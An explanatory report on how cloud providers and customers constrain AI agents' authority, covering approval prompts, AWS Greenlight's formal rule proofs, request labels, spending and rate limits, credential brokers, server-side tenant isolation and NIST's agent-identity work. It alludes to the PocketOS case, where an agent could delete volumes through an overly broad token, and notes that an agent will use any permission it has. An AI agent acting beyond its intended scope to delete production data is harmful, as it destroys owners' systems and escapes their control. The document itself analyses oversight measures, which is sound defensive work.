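European payment rules tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and recipient. The bank must show both, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. OpenID's standard for backchannel authentication, finished in 2021, offers a general way to reach the user. An application asks the provider for authorisation, and the provider contacts the user on another device. The application can include a short message about the request, but the provider still has to tie the user's answer to the exact action.

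Frequent approval requests again lead people to approve without reading. AWS presents its Greenlight service, also in preview since December 2026, as a way to reduce these requests. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), customers define rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. Even if a proof shows that a rule holds in every case the rule covers, the customer may have written the wrong rule, or the logical version of a sentence such as "never share customer data" may not match what the customer meant.

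| Feature | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on agents' requests | Refusal of chosen operations on the labelled route | Requests by other routes | The provider builds it; the owner writes the rules |
| Preview | An account of the effect at that moment | Later changes, without a version check | The provider |
| Spending limit | A maximum bill for the services it covers | Other costs and harm | The owner, when work stops |
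| Rate limit | A maximum number of operations in a period | The harm one operation can do | The owner, through slower work |
| Approval by the provider | That a person accepted what the provider showed | Whether the person understood it | The user, in time and attention |

### Whether owners need the provider's help

An owner can do much to limit an agent without any of these features. The agent can work in a separate account that holds only test data. It can have no credential for production, or reach production only through a broker that refuses dangerous requests. KBY Technologies argues that such basic measures still decide how safe an agent is, because an agent with a broad role has all of that role's power whatever its identity is called. AWS similarly tells customers to assume that an agent will use any permission it has. These measures also work with providers that have no features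 for agents.

The opposing argument is that useful work often requires a permission that only the provider can split into narrower ones. PocketOS needed a token for managing domains, but every token Railway offered could also delete volumes. Withholding production credentials from an agent makes it safe, but is little use to a company that wants the agent to repair production.

A broker that reads each request weakens but does not defeat this argument. It can limit what a broad token is used for when the danger is visible in the request itself, as at PocketOS, but it cannot supply the field missing from GitHub's merge tool or add an undo period to someone else's storage.

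The owners' side also depends on providers. A separate account protects production only because the provider keeps the two accounts apart, and withholding a credential works only because the provider rejects requests without one. The practical disagreement is therefore about how finely providers should divide the powers they already control. Coarse divisions are enough for an agent that reads reports or edits a test system, but an agent that changes production systems every day needs finer ones, and the owner can build only some of them.

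Providers have their own reason to check requests, which is to stop customers from seeing each other's data. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, study a document search service that several organisations share. When the service ranked documents only by relevance, 98% to 100% of their test queries exposed another organisation's data. Checks on the server stopped this. Checks in the customers' software would not have been enough, because a malicious customer can skip them. Arceo and Narsing accept that running an agent's tools on the server adds delay and gives customers less freedom in how they build agents. They consider local control sensible where all the users trust each other.

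### Incentives and lock-in

A provider that offers these controls takes on engineering work and complaints, as Railway did when customers could not remove volumes during its 48-hour delay. The controls also give customers a reason to use more of the provider's products. AWS, for example, adds its labels automatically only on MCP servers that it runs. On the page for its older servers, which customers run themselves, AWS Labs recommends the newer managed toolkit and lists the labels among its advantages. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, Hinchcliffe (2026) concludes that AWS wants to govern agents' work as well as supply the computing.

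The provider can also choose which agents may connect. Only agents that AWS has approved can register themselves for its browser sign-in, and developers of other agents have to contact AWS support. AWS's published list of supported addresses includes those for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Replit, as well as for programs running on the user's own computer. Screening can keep out fraudulent applications, but it also gives AWS, which has its own agent products, some power over its competitors.

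Rules written for one provider do not carry over to another. Google's access rules cannot control MCP servers outside Google Cloud, and AWS's labels exist only on AWS. A company that uses both has to write the rule "agents may not delete data" twice, once for operations and once for tools, and then check that both versions have the same effect. The company could run its own broker to apply one policy to both, but the broker would still need a separate translation for each service.

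### Official work on agent identity

A common standard would reduce this duplication. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to show how companies could identify software and AI agents, limit their authority and record whom they act for. The project would use existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. NIST asked for comments on its concept paper until early April.

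In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a wider initiative on agent standards, covering security and interoperability. Neither step required providers to label agents' requests, offer previews or divide their permissions more finely. The finished OAuth standards for narrower tokens also let providers decide how finely to divide permissions.
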